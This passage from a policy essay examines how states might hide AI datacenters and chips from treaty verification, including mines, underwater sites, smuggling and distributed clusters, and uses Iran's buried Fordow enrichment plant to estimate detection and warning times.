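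An owner that takes over an existing mine has no rock to remove, and the mine's roads, ventilation and power lines would not look suspicious. The main clues would be new cooling equipment and heavier power lines. Datacenters could also be hidden underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a finished underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection completely. Satellites would be more likely to detect it during construction, by imaging shipyards and cable-laying vessels, or when crews came to repair the chips. The main obstacle to building such a site is the amount of hands-on maintenance that large training runs need.

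Splitting a project across several sites makes it easier to discover but harder to stop. Suppose an owner builds ten small sites and a rival has a 20 percent chance of finding each one. The rival would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one, which would prove a breach, but only a 3 percent chance of finding at least half. On average it would find two, and the other eight could keep operating. The first discovery might lead to others if the sites shared suppliers or staff.

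Rules can make it more expensive to split secret training across many small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty requires registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, so a state might try to train a model on many smaller ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes also limiting each unregistered cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secret training and require five times as many clusters.

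### Counting chips

A datacenter needs chips, so a state could also look for undeclared datacenters by checking for missing chips. If inspectors could account for every advanced chip elsewhere, an unexplained tunnel would be much less worrying. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server manufacturers. They think even classified government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

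According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to an H100, they could fill a site of roughly 850 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out a hidden one.

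Smuggling is the clearest evidence of how many chips can disappear. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. That would be about a third of China's computing power. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch's median assumption is that investigators have detected a quarter of it. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

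Most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary Chinese datacenters, since the buyers had no reason to hide them from the Chinese government. But American officials do not know where all of the smuggled chips are, and American sales records do not cover the chips that China makes for itself. A credible count of chips would need inspectors in both countries' chip factories and an honest declaration of existing stocks.

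Missing chips might also be at a declared datacenter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes three ways to hide them there: among reported chips in a server room, in an area that supposedly contains none, or in a secret room. A secret hall beneath a declared datacenter would be a particular problem for a non-hardening norm, because observers would already expect power lines and heat at the site.

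### Leaks and estimates of success

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that datacenters and chips are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint. For the other inputs, a government has to rely on people and their records. The paper suggests interviews with researchers, anonymous channels for whistleblowers, financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals, and sting operations that offer researchers jobs on fake secret projects. Scher and Thiergart think states could have such human sources working within a year.

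A hidden datacenter is more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. If 2,000 people know about a site and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent, compared with 5 percent if only 100 people know. An authoritarian state can lower each person's chance of talking, but it still needs a large crew to dig out a buried site.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has tried to estimate how much computing power a determined state could hide. In its scenario *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips under joint monitoring. The group estimates that if China started a year before the agreement, it could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million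 H100-equivalents, roughly what the Colossus 2 datacenter has today, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later.

*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because less computing power means slower research. The forecasters' best guess is that a tenfold cut makes an intelligence recursion six times slower. If the same relationship held for a hundredfold cut, the recursion would be 36 times slower, and work that took the leading project four months would take the hidden one 12 years.

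These are guesses about a world with strict controls on chips, and the forecasters say their team disagreed about secret projects. A norm that covered only buildings would be much weaker, because a state could then move a far larger share of its chips underground. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation, which would be useful even without a norm.

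### Iran's buried enrichment sites

Iran has spent more than two decades putting nuclear facilities underground while several of the world's best intelligence services watched. An exiled opposition group publicly exposed the partly buried enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran built its next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

Iran told the IAEA about its Fordow enrichment plant on September 21, 2009. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew about it, and American officials said they had been watching the site for years. They said they had waited until its purpose was clear, because a tunnel in its early stages could have several uses. Iran said construction had begun in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of work at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. The public learned of the plant at least three years after the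 main construction began, but more than two years before enrichment started in December 2011.

The disclosure of Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow gave enough warning for diplomacy. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium there and admitted inspectors. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year. American bombers did not attack the plant until June 22, 2025, almost 16 years after its disclosure.

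US bombers dropped 12 of the largest American bunker-busting bombs on Iran's buried nuclear site at Fordow, aiming at two ventilation shafts. A buried datacenter would have similar weak points because it needs openings for cooling.

Officials disagreed about the results. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, made with low confidence, estimated that they had delayed Iran's program by a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated that the delay was up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought the damage was severe but that Iran could resume some enrichment within months. Some of the disagreement was about what to measure, since Iran could lose its main plants and still have hidden centrifuges and uranium.

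A year later, satellite images showed little movement at the three sites (Ynet, *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?*, 2026). That suggests the damage was lasting or that Iran had chosen to work elsewhere. The United States has attacked Natanz again since a new conflict began in February 2026 (Cook, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, 2026). UN experts estimate that Iran has more than 970 pounds (440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Observers think much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. The bombing damaged the plants but left it unclear what had happened to the enriched uranium, the most important material. Similarly, Ukraine's drones disabled Yandex's buildings, but its supercomputers may have survived.

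In 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran announced it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains, at a site now known as Pickaxe Mountain. Iran has not let inspectors in, and *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Analysts believe the site could withstand powerful bunker-busting bombs. The United States is developing ways to strike it, according to a CNN report described in Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026). Although the United States has known about the site for six years, it may still be unable to destroy it.

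In November 2026 a Washington research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, identified another deeply buried site, near Behjatabad. Visible work had begun in December 2025, so public discovery took about 11 months, even though a new road led toward the future tunnels by January. The group does not know what the site is for. Another analyst told Cook that it could be a missile base, and i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) notes that the images do not confirm any link to the nuclear program.

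Iran's record suggests that a large excavation is hard to keep secret for long, but that its purpose can stay secret for years. This record probably makes detection look easier than it would be in China, which is much larger, digs many more tunnels and has better defenses against foreign spies. It also includes only the sites that somebody found.

### Whether the warning would come in time

Warning time is the interval between detecting a breach and the moment it gives the builder an advantage. A gigawatt site would take about four years to bury at the fastest pace and eight or more at a slower one, so a rival that noticed two years into the work would still have at least two years to respond. But a smaller site in an existing mine might be ready in 18 months.

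To compare these cases, suppose that analysts have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret site during construction. They would have an even chance of finding it within about 14 months. The rival also needs time to establish what the site is for, complain, negotiate and, if necessary, stop the project. The table shows the chance of discovering each site early enough, depending on how long that response takes. The last two construction times are also assumptions.

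| Type of site | Construction time | Chance of timely discovery if the response takes one year | Chance if it takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt site, built slowly | 8 years | 99 percent | 95 percent |
| Gigawatt site, built as fast as possible | 4 years | 84 percent | 46 percent |
| Smaller site in an existing mine | 18 months | 26 percent | None |
| Chips moved into a finished tunnel | 6 months | None | None |

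A slow response can use up the time gained by detecting a site early. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years, longer than the fastest gigawatt site would take to build. For smaller sites, a faster way to settle questions, such as the right to visit a suspicious mine within days, would help more than better satellites.

A tunnel dug in advance is the hardest case for a norm against hardening. A government could dig it openly for storage or a military headquarters, leave it empty for years and install computers in a crisis. The norm would not be breached until the chips arrived, and then only a record of their movements, an informer or a sudden rise in power use would give any warning. Filling a gigawatt site would take thousands of racks, though, and few tunnels in any one country would have enough power and cooling to run them.

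A warning is most useful to a rival while the site is still under construction and within reach of the rival's weapons. But the rival must then be willing to act before it is certain of the danger, when it is most likely to be wrong.

### What the chips are doing

Finding a datacenter does not reveal what it is for. Heat and power use can show that its chips are busy, and more frequent images would make this easier to track. SatVu, a British satellite company, told DataCentreNews UK that its planned constellation could photograph a site in thermal infrared up to 20 times a day. But chips training a dangerous model may give off as much heat as chips answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

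The number of working chips can be hard to establish even at a site that is not secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an analysis in which Epoch AI judged that 110,000 Nvidia processors were operating at one site. Epoch based this on a battery installation that looked complete, turbines that seemed to be connected, and "earlier tweets from Elon Musk." Investigators looking for a secret bunker could presumably not rely on public statements from its owner.

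Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over datacenter inspectors because uranium enrichment leaves traces that are difficult to remove completely. In January 2023, swabs from Fordow revealed particles of uranium enriched to almost 84 percent, far above the level Iran had declared. Computation leaves no comparable physical trace, and an owner can erase a model and its records before inspectors arrive. Inspectors could still measure the depth of a buried datacenter and count its racks, which would be enough to prove a breach of a norm against hardening. To find out whether the project inside was dangerous, they would need access to the running chips or to records the owner could not alter.
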